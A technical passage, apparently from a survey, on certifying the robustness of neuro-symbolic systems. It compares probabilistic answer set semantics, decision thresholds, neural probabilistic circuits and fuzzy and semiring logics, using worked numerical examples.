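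If a perturbation can move *f*'s output between 0.8 and 0.95 and *g*'s between 0.5 and 0.7, the maximum-entropy value is at least 0.65, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The lower probability can fall to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which fails. The 0.40 figure assumes that the two readings are independent. Without that assumption, the lower probability could be as low as 0.30, the Fréchet lower bound. A credal interval covers only the uncertainty that the rules leave open, and it assumes that the basic choices are independent.

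Geh and colleagues tested both semantics on 10,000 images. Under the credal semantics, their system chose the digit with the highest upper probability and was right 89.99% of the time, compared with 89.73% under maximum entropy, a difference of 26 images. The choice of semantics hardly affected accuracy in this experiment. It matters more for a guarantee, which depends on the probability itself.

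### Total choices without a model

The formulas above break down if some total choice has no stable model. Take two independent facts and a constraint that forbids both:

```
0.9::a.
0.9::b.
:- a, b.
```

The total choice in which both facts are true has probability 0.81 and no stable model. Only 0.19 is left for the other three. There are several ways to deal with the missing 0.81:

| Treatment | *a* true | *a* false | No answer |
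|---|---|---|---|
| drop the inconsistent probability | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| divide the rest by 0.19 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0 |
| credal semantics | undefined | undefined | – |

NeurASP requires a program to be *coherent*, which means that every total choice has at least one stable model. By that definition, this program has no meaning in NeurASP. However, one of Yang and colleagues' own examples breaks this requirement. A network reads the 81 cells of a Sudoku puzzle, and constraints forbid repeated digits in a row, column or box. Many possible readings of the board violate these constraints and so have no stable model.

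The constraints are very useful there. After training on 15 boards, the network alone read 15% of the test boards without a mistake. Checking its readings against the constraints raised this to 49%, and also requiring that the puzzle have a solution raised it to 71%. A system that only has to find the likeliest consistent reading can ignore the lost probability, because dividing every remaining value by the same number keeps their order. The lost probability does matter when a system uses a threshold of 0.5, because the division can lift a value above it.

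SMProbLog extends ProbLog to stable models. *SMProbLog* (2021) excluded programs in which a total choice has no stable model. The 2023 version by Totis and colleagues accepts these programs and counts the probability of such choices as inconsistent. When a total choice has several stable models, SMProbLog splits its probability equally among them, as NeurASP does.

Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024) also report the inconsistent probability as a third number, in *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*. In one of their programs, a query has the interval [0.30, 0.58] and is true in the only stable model of a total choice with probability 0.12. When they add a constraint that removes this model, the interval becomes [0.18, 0.46], and they report 0.12 as inconsistent.

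Dropping the inconsistent probability is cautious if the claim is that *a* is likely, because the lost 0.81 counts against the claim. But if *a* is a hazard whose probability must stay below 0.1, the program above passes with 0.09, although the network gave the hazard a probability of 0.9. A safe test would add the inconsistent probability to the upper probability before comparing it with the limit, which gives 0.90 here.

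Dividing by the remaining probability causes a different problem, because the more probability the constraints remove, the more the result can depend on small changes in the network's outputs. P-log, another probabilistic language based on stable models, renormalizes in this way, according to Cozman and Mauá. If *b* stays at 0.9 and the output for *a* ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, the unnormalized probability of *a* moves only from 0.085 to 0.095, but the renormalized probability moves from 0.36 to 0.66 and crosses the threshold.

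Constraints can also make a guarantee empty. If the programmers of the driving system added their safety rules to the program as constraints, renormalization would condition on those rules, so the program would give them a probability of 1 however badly the car drives.

dPASP offers eight semantics, which combine credal or maximum-entropy probabilities with one of four ways of selecting models. The default is credal with stable models. Every total choice must have at least one selected model. The L-stable option uses the stable models if there are any and otherwise allows models in which some atoms are undefined. This gives the rules about the headache and the cold a model in which both atoms are undefined. It doesn't help with `:- a, b.`, because *a* and *b* are both facts in the problematic total choice, so making atoms undefined can't satisfy the constraint.

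A small change in the code gets around this. The map-colouring program forbids clashes with a cycle instead of a constraint, and we can do the same for *a* and *b*:

```
clash :- a, b, not clash.
```

Under stable models, this line has the same effect as the constraint. Under L-stable or well-founded models, `clash` is undefined when both facts are true, but *a* is still true, so its probability is 0.9. An engineer who reads "the program forbids *a* and *b* together" therefore cannot tell whether the certified number for *a* is based on 0.09, 0.474 or 0.9.

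### Facts with intervals

dPASP also accepts an interval in place of a probability. A programmer can write

```
[0.2, 0.4]::insomnia.
```

and the solver considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.4. Geh and colleagues call this a credal fact, and it works only under the credal semantics. They intend it for knowledge that people can state only roughly, but the interval could just as well come from a neural network verifier.

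To answer a query *q* given some evidence *e*, dPASP goes through the total choices and builds four polynomials. Each one adds up the probabilities of the total choices that meet a condition:

| Polynomial | Condition on the stable models of the total choice |
|---|---|
| *A* | *e* and *q* are true in all of them |
| *B* | *e* and *q* are true in at least one |
| *C* | *e* is true and *q* is false in all of them |
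| *D* | *e* is true and *q* is false in at least one |

The variables are the unknown probabilities of the credal facts. The solver then computes

$$\underline{P}(q \mid e) = \min \frac{A}{A + D}, \qquad \overline{P}(q \mid e) = \max \frac{B}{B + C}$$

over all values that the intervals allow. To make *q* as unlikely as possible, the first fraction counts *q* only where the rules force it and counts the opposite wherever the rules permit it. The second fraction does the reverse.

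Without evidence, both denominators equal 1, because a total choice either has *q* true in all its stable models or has *q* false in at least one. *A* and *D* therefore sum to 1, and so do *B* and *C*. For `work`, *A* is *p* and *B* is 1, which gives [0.2, 1], the same interval we got by combining the verifier's range with the credal semantics by hand.

With evidence, the bounds can depend on all four polynomials. Suppose we learn that the person works and ask whether they have insomnia. *A* and *B* are both *p*, *C* is 0 and *D* is 1 − *p*. The lower probability is the minimum of *p*, which is 0.2. The upper probability is *p*/*p* = 1, because the rules allow the case where people always sleep unless insomnia prevents it, and in that case everyone who works has insomnia.

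Each polynomial is multilinear, so if we vary one credal fact's probability and hold the others fixed, both fractions have a linear numerator and a linear denominator. Such a fraction is monotone as long as its denominator stays positive, so the extremes of both fractions are again at corners of the box.

A credal fact covers a single yes-or-no statement. It suits a sigmoid output, but separate intervals for the ten outputs of a softmax would again allow combinations that don't add up to 1. dPASP can train networks only under the maximum-entropy semantics with stable models, and Geh and colleagues describe training under the credal semantics as an open problem. A team that wants a credal guarantee therefore has to train its network under the maximum-entropy semantics and verify it under the credal semantics.

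### How a preference closes the interval

Programmers often prefer some solutions to others. Answer set programs express this with *weak constraints*, which penalize unwanted situations instead of forbidding them. *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) adds weak constraints to the credal semantics. The extended semantics uses only the stable models with the lowest penalty for each total choice.

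They prove that this can only narrow the interval. The optimal stable models are a subset of all stable models, so a query that was true in every stable model is still true in all that remain, and a query that was true in none is still true in none.

If the preference concerns the query itself, the interval shrinks to a single number. The paper's example has two facts, *a* with probability 0.2 and *b* with probability 0.3. The query *q* follows from *a*, while *b* alone allows either *q* or its alternative. Without a preference, the credal interval for *q* is [0.2, 0.44]. Penalizing the alternative gives 0.44, and penalizing *q* gives 0.2.

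The effect on the insomnia program is larger. This line assigns a cost of 1 to every stable model in which the person sleeps:

```
:~ sleep. [1]
```

Without insomnia, working now has no penalty and sleeping has a penalty of 1, so only the model with `work` remains. The probability of `work` is therefore 1 for every output of the network. If the line penalizes `work` instead, the person sleeps whenever possible and the probability of `work` is *p*, which can be as low as 0.2. The size of the penalty makes no difference here, since 1 and 1,000 both exclude the model with the higher penalty, so a mild preference has the same effect on the bound as a strict rule.

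This is appropriate if the weak constraint describes how the system actually chooses, as when a scheduler picks the cheapest plan. If the constraint only expresses what the programmer hopes people will do, adding that one line to the program can make a failed guarantee pass.

Most preferences in practice concern something other than the query and do not narrow the interval to a single probability. In another example from the same paper, three reviewers are available for two submissions, with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The preferences, in order of priority, are that no submission has more than two reviewers, that every submission has at least one, and that reviewers have similar workloads. The query is whether some reviewer gets fewer than two submissions, and its interval is [0.336, 0.788].

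We can reconstruct both ends. All three reviewers are available with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. In that case, at least one of them must get fewer than two papers, because two papers with at most two reviewers each allow only four reviews. Exactly two reviewers are available with probability 0.452, and they can either take one paper each or both review both papers. These plans are equally good, so this case counts only towards the upper end. A single available reviewer has to take both papers, so that case counts towards neither end.

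Weak constraints can also make an inconsistent program consistent. If we replace `:- a, b.` with a weak constraint, the total choice in which both facts are true keeps its only stable model. That model violates the weak constraint, but it is still optimal because the total choice has no other stable model. The probability of *a* is then 0.9, as if there were no constraint, because preferences only compare stable models of the same total choice and never make a total choice less likely.

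### The cost of each reading

For programs without variables, the well-founded semantics is the easiest to compute. Each step settles at least one more atom until the model is complete, so there are never more steps than atoms. Deciding whether the probability that a query is true exceeds a threshold therefore stays in PP, the complexity class for majority questions. Cozman and Mauá show that this problem is already PP-hard for ordinary programs without cycles.

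Under the credal reading, a solver must also run a search for each total choice. To count a total choice towards the lower probability, it must show that no stable model makes the query false, and there may be exponentially many candidates. The threshold question is complete for PP^NP, the class of majority questions in which each check may use answers to NP problems. Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues prove that weak constraints leave this class unchanged. According to Azzolini and Riguzzi, unrestricted rules with an "or" on the left-hand side raise the difficulty by another level.

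Maximum entropy requires the number of stable models, which finding one or ruling one out doesn't provide. A program with twenty separate pairs of rules like those for sleep and work has about a million stable models for a single total choice. dPASP counts them by listing them all, and Geh and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exact inference to programs with few uncertain choices. They give no complexity class for the maximum-entropy reading. But counting stable models is #P-hard even without probabilities, because a program's stable models can represent the valid colourings of a map, and counting those is #P-hard.

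As with the driving circuit, much of this work depends only on the rules, so a verifier would not have to repeat it for every image. There may still be too many total choices to list, but knowledge compilation helps. In Azzolini and Riguzzi's experiments, exact credal inference was much faster with knowledge compilation than with listing stable models, though it remained feasible only for small programs.

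## Does a bound on a probability settle the system's decision?

The verifier returns a bound on a probability, whichever semantics a team chooses. The system must still turn probabilities into a decision, such as whether a car brakes or accelerates, or which sum a digit reader outputs. The bound may or may not cover that step.

Take an image for which the action selector outputs 0.55 for accelerating and 0.45 for braking, while the object detector outputs 0.55 for a red light and 0 for a car in front. An engineer could ask four different questions about it:

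| Question | What the answer is | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the driving rules hold? | probability of a constraint | 0.698 |
| Must the car brake? | probability of a label | 0.55 |
| Do the rules hold, given that the car accelerates? | conditional probability | 0.45 |
| What does the car do? | action | it accelerates |

A constraint is a formula that should be true, and a label is one of several competing answers. The last row assumes the car takes the action with the higher output.

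### A rule that probably holds, and a car that breaks it

Manginas and colleagues test robustness by comparing the quantity in the top row with 0.5. This image could pass comfortably even though its most probable symbols, "accelerate" and "red light", together break the rules.

The driving polynomial gives 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.698. This is a weighted average over the two actions, with a value of 1 for braking and 0.45, the probability of a clear road, for accelerating. The average would be correct for a car that chose its action at random with these probabilities. A car that takes the likelier action accelerates for this image, but the braking output still contributes 0.45 to the total.

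The mismatch can be more extreme. With probabilities of 0.51 for accelerating and 0.96 for a red light, the rules hold with probability 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.04 = 0.51. The image passes, and the car accelerates even though its detector assigns a 96% probability to the light being red.

An image can also fail even though its most probable symbols obey the rules. Suppose the outputs are 0.9 for accelerating, 0.1 for braking, and 0.49 each for a red light and a car in front. The most probable symbols are "accelerate", "no red light" and "no car in front", which obey the rules. But the probability that the rules hold is only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.334. Here the low probability seems a better guide than the most probable symbols, because they include neither hazard even though, under independence, there is a 74% chance of at least one.

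The dashcam experiment probably contains cases of this mismatch. The action selector was right on 96.3% of the test frames, so it chose the wrong action on about 23. Only about 20 frames failed the test at the smallest radius, so at least three seem to have passed with the wrong action. Some or all of these may be harmless, since braking on a clear road doesn't match the label but breaks no rule.

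Raising the threshold to 0.75 would help. Under the circuit's independence assumption, the probability that the rules fail is the accelerating output times the probability of a hazard. If both are above 0.5, their product is above 0.25. So a proof that the rules hold with a probability of at least 0.75 shows that the set contains no image for which the car accelerates and a hazard is more likely than not.

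Programs with more symbols need higher thresholds. With *n* independent yes-or-no symbols, the most probable combination can have a probability as low as $1/2^n$, so in general only a constraint probability above $1 - 1/2^n$ proves that the most probable combination satisfies the constraint. For ten symbols, this threshold is about 0.999.

### Checking the action itself

A verifier could instead test the action directly. If the braking output is higher than the accelerating output for every image in the perturbation set, the car brakes for all of them, and the detector's outputs don't matter. If the accelerating output is higher for some images, the road should be clear in those images.

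Let *k* be the probability of a clear road, $(1-r)(1-c)$. One reasonable requirement is that for every image in the set, either *b* is greater than *a* or *k* is greater than 0.5:

$$\max(b - a,\; k - 0.5) > 0$$

For the image in the table, the two differences are −0.10 and −0.05, so the image fails the test. With the same action outputs but only 0.1 for each hazard, *k* is 0.81 and the image passes. An engineer might well want a threshold above 0.5 for a clear road, and can change it. The test needs no new verifier, because max(*u*, *v*) equals *v* + ReLU(*u* − *v*), and neural network verifiers already handle ReLU.

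Manginas and colleagues mention earlier work by Akintunde and colleagues (2020) that also verifies behaviour, in this case of groups of agents that perceive with neural networks and select actions with ordinary control logic. Their tool translates claims about what the agents can bring about over time into mixed-integer linear programs. It has no probabilistic reasoning, so it does not need to turn a probability into an action.

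A system can also be designed so that its actions cannot break the rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* describes a spectrum from networks trained without requirements, which need checking from outside, to networks with the requirements built into their architecture. *A-NeSI*, a faster, approximate alternative to DeepProbLog's exact inference, can guarantee that its predictions satisfy logical constraints at test time.

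Such a guarantee is stronger than a bound on the constraint's probability, but how useful it is depends on which symbols the system may change to satisfy the constraint. Suppose a system outputs the most probable combination of symbols that obeys the driving rules. If the probabilities are 0.56 for accelerating and 0.55 for a red light, and there is no car in front, "accelerate, no red light" has probability 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.252, and "brake, red light" has 0.44 × 0.55 = 0.242. The system outputs the first combination, which obeys the rules, but the car accelerates at what is probably a red light.

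If the system instead adds up the probabilities of the permitted combinations for each action, braking gets 0.44 and accelerating still gets 0.252, so the car brakes. The network outputs and the rules are the same in both cases. Only the step from probabilities to a decision differs, so a guarantee about the action has to include that step.

### Threshold and margin tests for labels

In digit addition, too, the most probable combination of digits may not give the most probable sum. Suppose each of two images shows a 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

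| Sum | Pairs of digits | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0+0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0+1, 1+0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0+2, 1+1, 2+0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1+2, 2+1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2+2 | 0.09 |

The most likely sum is 2, even though the most likely digit in each image is 0, because three pairs of digits contribute to a sum of 2. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of these pairs, so it answers 2, while a program that first picked the most likely digit for each image would answer 0.

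There are two natural ways to certify a label. A *threshold test* requires the label's probability to stay above a fixed number, such as 0.5. A *margin test* requires it to stay above the probability of every other label. In the table, the sum of 2 fails a threshold of 0.5 even without perturbation, but its probability is 0.09 higher than that of the next most likely sum, and it passes the margin test.

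Any label that stays above 0.5 also passes the margin test, because the others share less than 0.5. For a yes-or-no query the two tests are equivalent. With more labels, the margin test is enough if the system always outputs the likeliest one. The threshold test suits a system that answers only when it is fairly sure and otherwise hands the case to a person. (A system can also output a set of labels, as in conformal prediction.)

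A verifier can lose precision in a margin test if it bounds each label separately. Suppose the probability of the correct sum ranges from 0.30 to 0.45 over the perturbation set, and its only serious rival is always exactly 0.10 lower. The rival then ranges from 0.20 to 0.35. The correct sum is more probable for every image, but comparing the two ranges can't prove this because they overlap. Bounding the difference between the two probabilities would prove it. Plain interval propagation can't give a tight enough bound because of the dependency problem, so the verifier needs a method that tracks how the two probabilities vary together.

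### Stable sums from unstable digits

A certified sum gives little information about the digits that were added. Suppose one image is a 3 with probability *p* and otherwise a 5, while the other is a 5 with probability *p* and otherwise a 3. The sum is 8 with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The only other possible sums, 6 and 10, each have probability $p(1-p)$.

If a perturbation lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.1, both readings flip, so the network misreads both images. The probability of 8 falls from 0.82 to 0.50 at *p* = 0.5, then returns to 0.82, while the probabilities of 6 and 10 never exceed 0.25. The sum of 8 therefore passes the margin test throughout, despite the misreadings.

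Stable digits don't guarantee a stable sum either. In the three-value example, suppose the probability of a 0 rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in both images, and the probabilities of 1 and 2 drop to 0.2 each. The most likely digit stays 0 in both images, but a sum of 0 now has probability 0.36 and a sum of 2 only 0.28, so the system's answer changes from 2 to 0.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted networks support the same conclusion. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the network learns to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2026) tested neuro-symbolic models on four reasoning tasks. How much symbolic reasoning improved the robustness of the final answers depended strongly on the task's logic. The network still learned the trigger, so an engineer who saw only the stable answers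 would have no sign that the symbols were compromised.

### When evidence magnifies a small change

As in the traffic program, a conditional probability can change far more than the network outputs. Let *a* and *b* be two independent statements, and suppose we learn that exactly one of them is true. The probability of *a* is then

$$P(a \mid \text{exactly one}) = \frac{p_a(1-p_b)}{p_a(1-p_b) + p_b(1-p_a)}$$

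where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the network's outputs for the two statements. If both are 0.99, the answer is 0.0099 / 0.0198 = 0.50. If $p_a$ drops to 0.98, it is 0.0098 / 0.0296 = 0.33, and if $p_a$ rises to 0.999, it is 0.91.

The network gave both statements a probability close to 1, but the evidence implies that one of them is false. Which one is more likely to be false depends on which had the slightly lower probability, and few people would trust a difference as small as that between 0.98 and 0.99 to settle the question. Even if a verifier certified each output to within 0.01, which would indicate a very stable network, the conditional odds could still change from even to two to one against one of the statements.

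The formula contains a division, but the circuits of Manginas and colleagues only add, subtract and multiply. A threshold test can avoid the division. The conditional probability of *a* is above 0.5 exactly when "*a* is true and *b* is false" is more probable than "*b* is true and *a* is false". Both probabilities are ordinary weighted model counts, so a verifier can bound their difference, provided the evidence never has probability 0. In this example the condition simplifies to $p_a > p_b$. The certificate would prove which side of 0.5 the answer is on, but would not give a range for it.

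### Why a fixed circuit cannot enlarge the change

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a result that at first seems to contradict this example. A *neural probabilistic circuit* (NPC) is an image classifier with two parts. A network reads attributes from the image, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A *probabilistic circuit* then supplies the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. Training fits this circuit to labelled data, whereas DeepProbLog compiles its circuit from rules. The probability of class *y* for an image *x* is

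$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} P(\mathbf{a} \mid x)\, P_w(y \mid \mathbf{a})$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ runs over all combinations of attributes and *w* stands for the circuit's learned parameters.

They measure changes by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, changing 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.6 and 0.4 gives a distance of 0.1. They prove that the distance between the class distributions for two images is at most the distance between the attribute distributions. If the attributes are independent given the image, the class distance is also at most the sum of the distances for the separate attributes.

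This is because the circuit divides the probability of each attribute combination among the classes in fixed shares that add up to 1. If a perturbation moves 0.01 of probability from "red circle" to "blue circle", at most 0.01 can move between classes, and less if the two combinations have some classes in common. Ordinary rules are the special case in which one class gets all of a combination's probability, so the same argument covers digit sums and the driving polynomial.

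This gives a certificate for labels that takes little computation, because the verifier has to bound only the network's outputs. If the attribute distributions move by at most δ (delta) in total, the winning label can lose at most δ and another label can gain at most δ, so the winner cannot change if its original lead exceeds 2δ. In the three-value example, the sum of 2 leads by 0.09, so it stays ahead as long as the distributions for the two images together move by less than 0.045. The certificate is less precise because it doesn't account for how the rules use the network's outputs.

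The theorem does not cover conditioning on evidence, because the shares are then no longer fixed. The term $P_w(y \mid \mathbf{a})$ is also a conditional probability, but it is the same for every image once training ends. When we learn that exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, we divide by the probability of that evidence, which depends on the image. In the example, the joint distribution changes by 0.01 and the evidence has probability 0.0198, so dividing can increase the change to at most about 0.51. The actual change was 0.17, seventeen times the change in the network's output.

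The robustness of an NPC can depend on its circuit as well as its attribute network. For example, a circuit that gave every attribute combination the same class probabilities would never change its answer. Chen and Zhao conclude that robustness depends only on the attribute network, which is true of their upper bound but not of the actual robustness.

The theorem also concerns an average over all images of the worst change that a perturbation can cause in each one. If the average is 0.01, every image might change by 0.01, or one image in a hundred might change completely and the rest not at all. At most one image in fifty can change by 0.5 or more, but the average doesn't identify which ones, so it is no guarantee for the photograph that a car has just taken. However, the proof establishes the inequality for each image before taking the average, and anyone who has verified bounds on the attributes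 for a particular image can use that version.

### Robustness from a different score

Chen and Zhao also propose a *robust neural probabilistic circuit* (RNPC), which keeps the same trained network and circuit and changes only how the system combines them. The method resembles an error-correcting code, in which valid messages differ enough that a receiver can repair a few wrong symbols.

In one of their datasets, MNIST-Add3, each image contains three digits and the class is their sum. The dataset uses only ten triples, such as 6-3-7 and 9-6-8, and any two of them differ in all three positions. If an attack changes the reading of one digit, the result is still closer to the original triple than to any other allowed triple. In general, if combinations from different classes differ in at least *d* attributes, the system can repair up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong attributes. Chen and Zhao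 call this number the *radius*. It counts attributes and does not measure the size of the perturbation set.

RNPC gives each class the total probability of its *neighbourhood*, which contains the combinations allowed for that class and any others within the radius. Suppose an attack on an image of 6-3-7 lowers the probability of the 6 to 0.1, while the other two correct digits stay at 0.95. The exact triple then has probability 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.09, but the probability that at most one digit is wrong is still 0.91, all of which counts towards the correct sum of 16.

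RNPC is also faster than NPC. For five digits, NPC has to query its circuit for all 100,000 combinations, while RNPC queries it for only the ten allowed ones. Measured inference time on the five-digit dataset was 16.5 seconds for NPC and 8.6 seconds for RNPC.

But RNPC's score is no longer the probability that the digits add up to 16. If a picture really shows 1-3-7, the sum is 11, but RNPC would answer 16 because 6-3-7 is the nearest allowed triple. This is reasonable if such pictures never occur, and Chen and Zhao ensured this by building the datasets from the allowed combinations. It would be a mistake for general addition. A certificate for RNPC's answer therefore shows which allowed triple is nearest to the network's reading, which is a statement about the sum only under the assumption that no other triples occur.

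RNPC's final probabilities also involve a division. With three digits, each of the ten neighbourhoods contains 28 triples, so they cover only 280 of the 1,000 possible triples. The system drops the probability of the other 720 and rescales the rest, much like a solver that renormalizes after removing inconsistent total choices. Chen and Zhao's bound for RNPC therefore uses the *relative* change in each neighbourhood's probability. If a neighbourhood's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the bound is 3, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1. A margin test avoids this problem because every class has the same denominator, so a verifier can compare the scores before the division.

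### Is the new score provably more robust?

Chen and Zhao say that RNPC is provably more robust than NPC under certain conditions. Their main comparison assumes that the attribute network satisfies *differential privacy*, which here means that a permitted perturbation can multiply or divide each attribute probability by at most a fixed factor. From this they derive a number α that limits the relative change in the probability of any attribute combination. Their bound on the change in the final prediction is α for RNPC and α times half the number of attribute combinations for NPC, which is 500α for three digits.

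The comparison does not establish an advantage for RNPC, because the bound for NPC is much looser than necessary. The probabilities of all combinations add up to 1, so if each changes by at most a fraction α of itself, the absolute changes add up to at most α. The total variation distance is half of that sum, so NPC's prediction changes by at most α/2, which is smaller than the bound for RNPC.

The paper presents a case in which both of its bounds are supposed to be exact, but some combinations in that case rise from probability 0 to a positive probability, and no finite factor can bound such an increase. A second theorem, in the appendix, limits RNPC's bound to at most NPC's bound divided by the smallest neighbourhood probability. With ten separate neighbourhoods, that probability is at most 0.1, so RNPC's bound could be ten times NPC's and still satisfy the theorem. The evidence for RNPC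 therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Attacks on digits, faces and traffic signs

Chen and Zhao tested four datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, one contains synthetic faces with eight attributes such as hair colour and glasses, and one contains German traffic signs with four attributes. Without attacks, NPC and RNPC were almost equally accurate:

| Dataset | Attributes | Radius | NPC | RNPC |
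|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| CelebA-Syn (faces) | 8 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| GTSRB-Sub (traffic signs) | 4 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% |

The attacker then changed each pixel by up to 0.11, or about 28 of 255 brightness levels, to make the network misread one attribute. On five-digit addition, NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. RNPC's advantage was largest when the number of attacked digits was within the radius. It beat the best of the other models by up to 45 percentage points with one attacked digit out of three, and by 37 points with two out of five. On the faces, both models remained highly accurate and RNPC had no clear advantage.

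It did not help much on the traffic signs either. Diamond-shaped signs are always white in that dataset, so the network may have learned to infer colour from shape. An attack on one attribute also made the network's predictions of the others worse, and the number of errors exceeded the radius of 1. Training on attacked images reduced this effect and made both models more robust.

These results come from attacks, so they are not certificates. The perturbations are, however, about a hundred times larger than the radius of 0.001 at which Manginas and colleagues verified most of their digit sums. The attacks aimed to make the network misread chosen attributes. An attacker targeting RNPC's final answer would instead try to push the whole reading into another class's neighbourhood, which might take a smaller perturbation than the results suggest.

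The classes are far apart because of how Chen and Zhao built the datasets. In the original traffic-sign collection, some classes differ in only one attribute, so the radius is 0 and RNPC can't repair any errors. Chen and Zhao selected and merged classes to raise the radius to 1. They also suggest adding new attributes, which requires more labelling, or repeating existing ones. Repetition increases the nominal distance, but if one network output supplies both copies, an attack that changes one also changes the other.

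Chen and Zhao also varied the radius that RNPC uses on five-digit addition. At a radius of 5, every neighbourhood contains all 100,000 combinations, so each class's weight is the same for every image and the input has no effect. The prediction then changes by 0 under any perturbation, which is perfect robustness by their measure. Accuracy was 29.9%, with or without an attack. Three of the ten allowed combinations in this dataset add up to 26, so the model presumably predicted 26 for every image.

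## What changes when truth comes in degrees other than probabilities?

RNPC ranks classes by a number between 0 and 1 that is not the probability of the answer. Other systems go further and replace the operations of probability throughout, while keeping the rules and the network outputs. This often reduces the computation needed, and a verifier can still bound the result, but the bound then applies to a quantity other than the probability of the answer.

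### One program, several algebras

ProbLog multiplies the probabilities within each total choice and adds up the products. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024) show in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* that other pairs of operations can replace multiplication and addition, provided they form a *commutative semiring*. In a commutative semiring, each operation gives the same result in any order and grouping, "multiplication" distributes over "addition", and two special values behave like 0 and 1. The labels on the facts can then be preferences or distances, and the label of "not *a*" need not be 1 minus the label of *a*.

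In the driving example with outputs of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, five combinations satisfied the rules. Four semirings combine them as follows:

| Within a combination | Across combinations | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | add | 0.724 | probability that the rules hold |
| multiply | take the largest | 0.336 | probability of the likeliest permitted combination |
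| take the smallest | take the largest | 0.6 | a degree, not a probability |
| and | or | true | the rules can be satisfied |

Replacing the plus sign in the short polynomial $b + a(1-r)(1-c)$ with "take the largest" gives 0.7 instead of 0.336. The polynomial relies on "red light" and "no red light" adding up to 1, but the larger of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.6. A circuit simplified for probabilities may therefore give wrong results in another semiring.

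De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the differences between systems in another way. They write inference as an integral over interpretations $\omega$, which are assignments of values to the symbols:

$$F(\varphi) = \int l(\varphi, \omega)\; b(\varphi, \omega)\; dm(\omega)$$

The *logic function* $l$ measures whether, or how far, the interpretation $\omega$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$. The *belief function* $b$ gives the weight of $\omega$ and usually comes from a neural network. If there are finitely many interpretations, the measure $m$ counts them, so the integral becomes a sum. In DeepProbLog, $l$ is 0 or 1 and $b$ is a product of probabilities, which gives the weighted model count. Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic, puts all the weight on a single interpretation, in which a symbol can have a value such as 0.5.

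In their example, a person is happy only with a coffee or a publication. Suppose the person is certainly happy and a network outputs 0.5 for coffee and 0.5 for publication. DeepProbLog treats these as independent probabilities, so the rule holds with probability 0.75. A fuzzy system can instead add the two values, which satisfies the rule to degree 1. The fuzzy system treats the 0.5 for coffee as a degree of truth, something like having half a coffee, rather than as an even chance of having one.

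### Three fuzzy logics and "*a* or not *a*"

Fuzzy logics differ in how they compute "and" and "or". The table compares three common ones with probability, taking "not *a*" to be 1 − *a*. The last two columns give the value of "*a* or not *a*".

| Logic | *a* and *b* | *a* or *b* | At *a* = 0.5 | For *a* from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(*a*, *b*) | max(*a*, *b*) | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
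| product | *ab* | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.76 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | min(1, *a* + *b*) | 1 | 1 |
| probability | depends on their relation | depends on their relation | 1 | 1 |

If a verifier has bounded *a* between 0.4 and 0.6, it can prove that the product value of "*a* or not *a*" never falls below 0.75. The proof is sound, but 0.75 is a degree of satisfaction, not a probability. "*a* or not *a*" is true in every possible world, so its probability is 1. The product value is lower because it comes from applying the formula for independent statements to a statement and its own negation.

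For a single "and" or "or", each logic gives the probability under some assumption about dependence. The product formulas assume independence. Gödel's formulas assume the largest possible overlap between the two statements and Łukasiewicz's assume the smallest, so they give the Fréchet bounds. Problems arise when a logic applies one assumption to every pair of statements, however they are related. Łukasiewicz's "or" is right for *a* and "not *a*", which exclude each other, but it also gives 1 for the coffee and the publication, even though both might be missing.

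The name of a logic doesn't always determine the calculation either. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) uses 1 − *a* for negation in Gödel logic. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) lists a different negation for the Gödel and product logics, which equals 1 when *a* is 0, and 0 otherwise. With that negation, both logics give "*a* or not *a*" the value 0.5 at *a* = 0.5.

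### Possibility and necessity

In possibility theory, an event is as possible as its most possible case. An event *A* has a *possibility* Π(*A*) and a *necessity* N(*A*), with

$$\Pi(A \text{ or } B) = \max(\Pi(A), \Pi(B)), \qquad N(A) = 1 - \Pi(\text{not } A)$$

In possibility theory, an event we know nothing about has possibility 1 and necessity 0. Baaj and Marquis (2025) use this theory in *П-NeSy* to reason about neural outputs. They describe possibility and necessity measures as the simplest non-trivial system of upper and lower probabilities.

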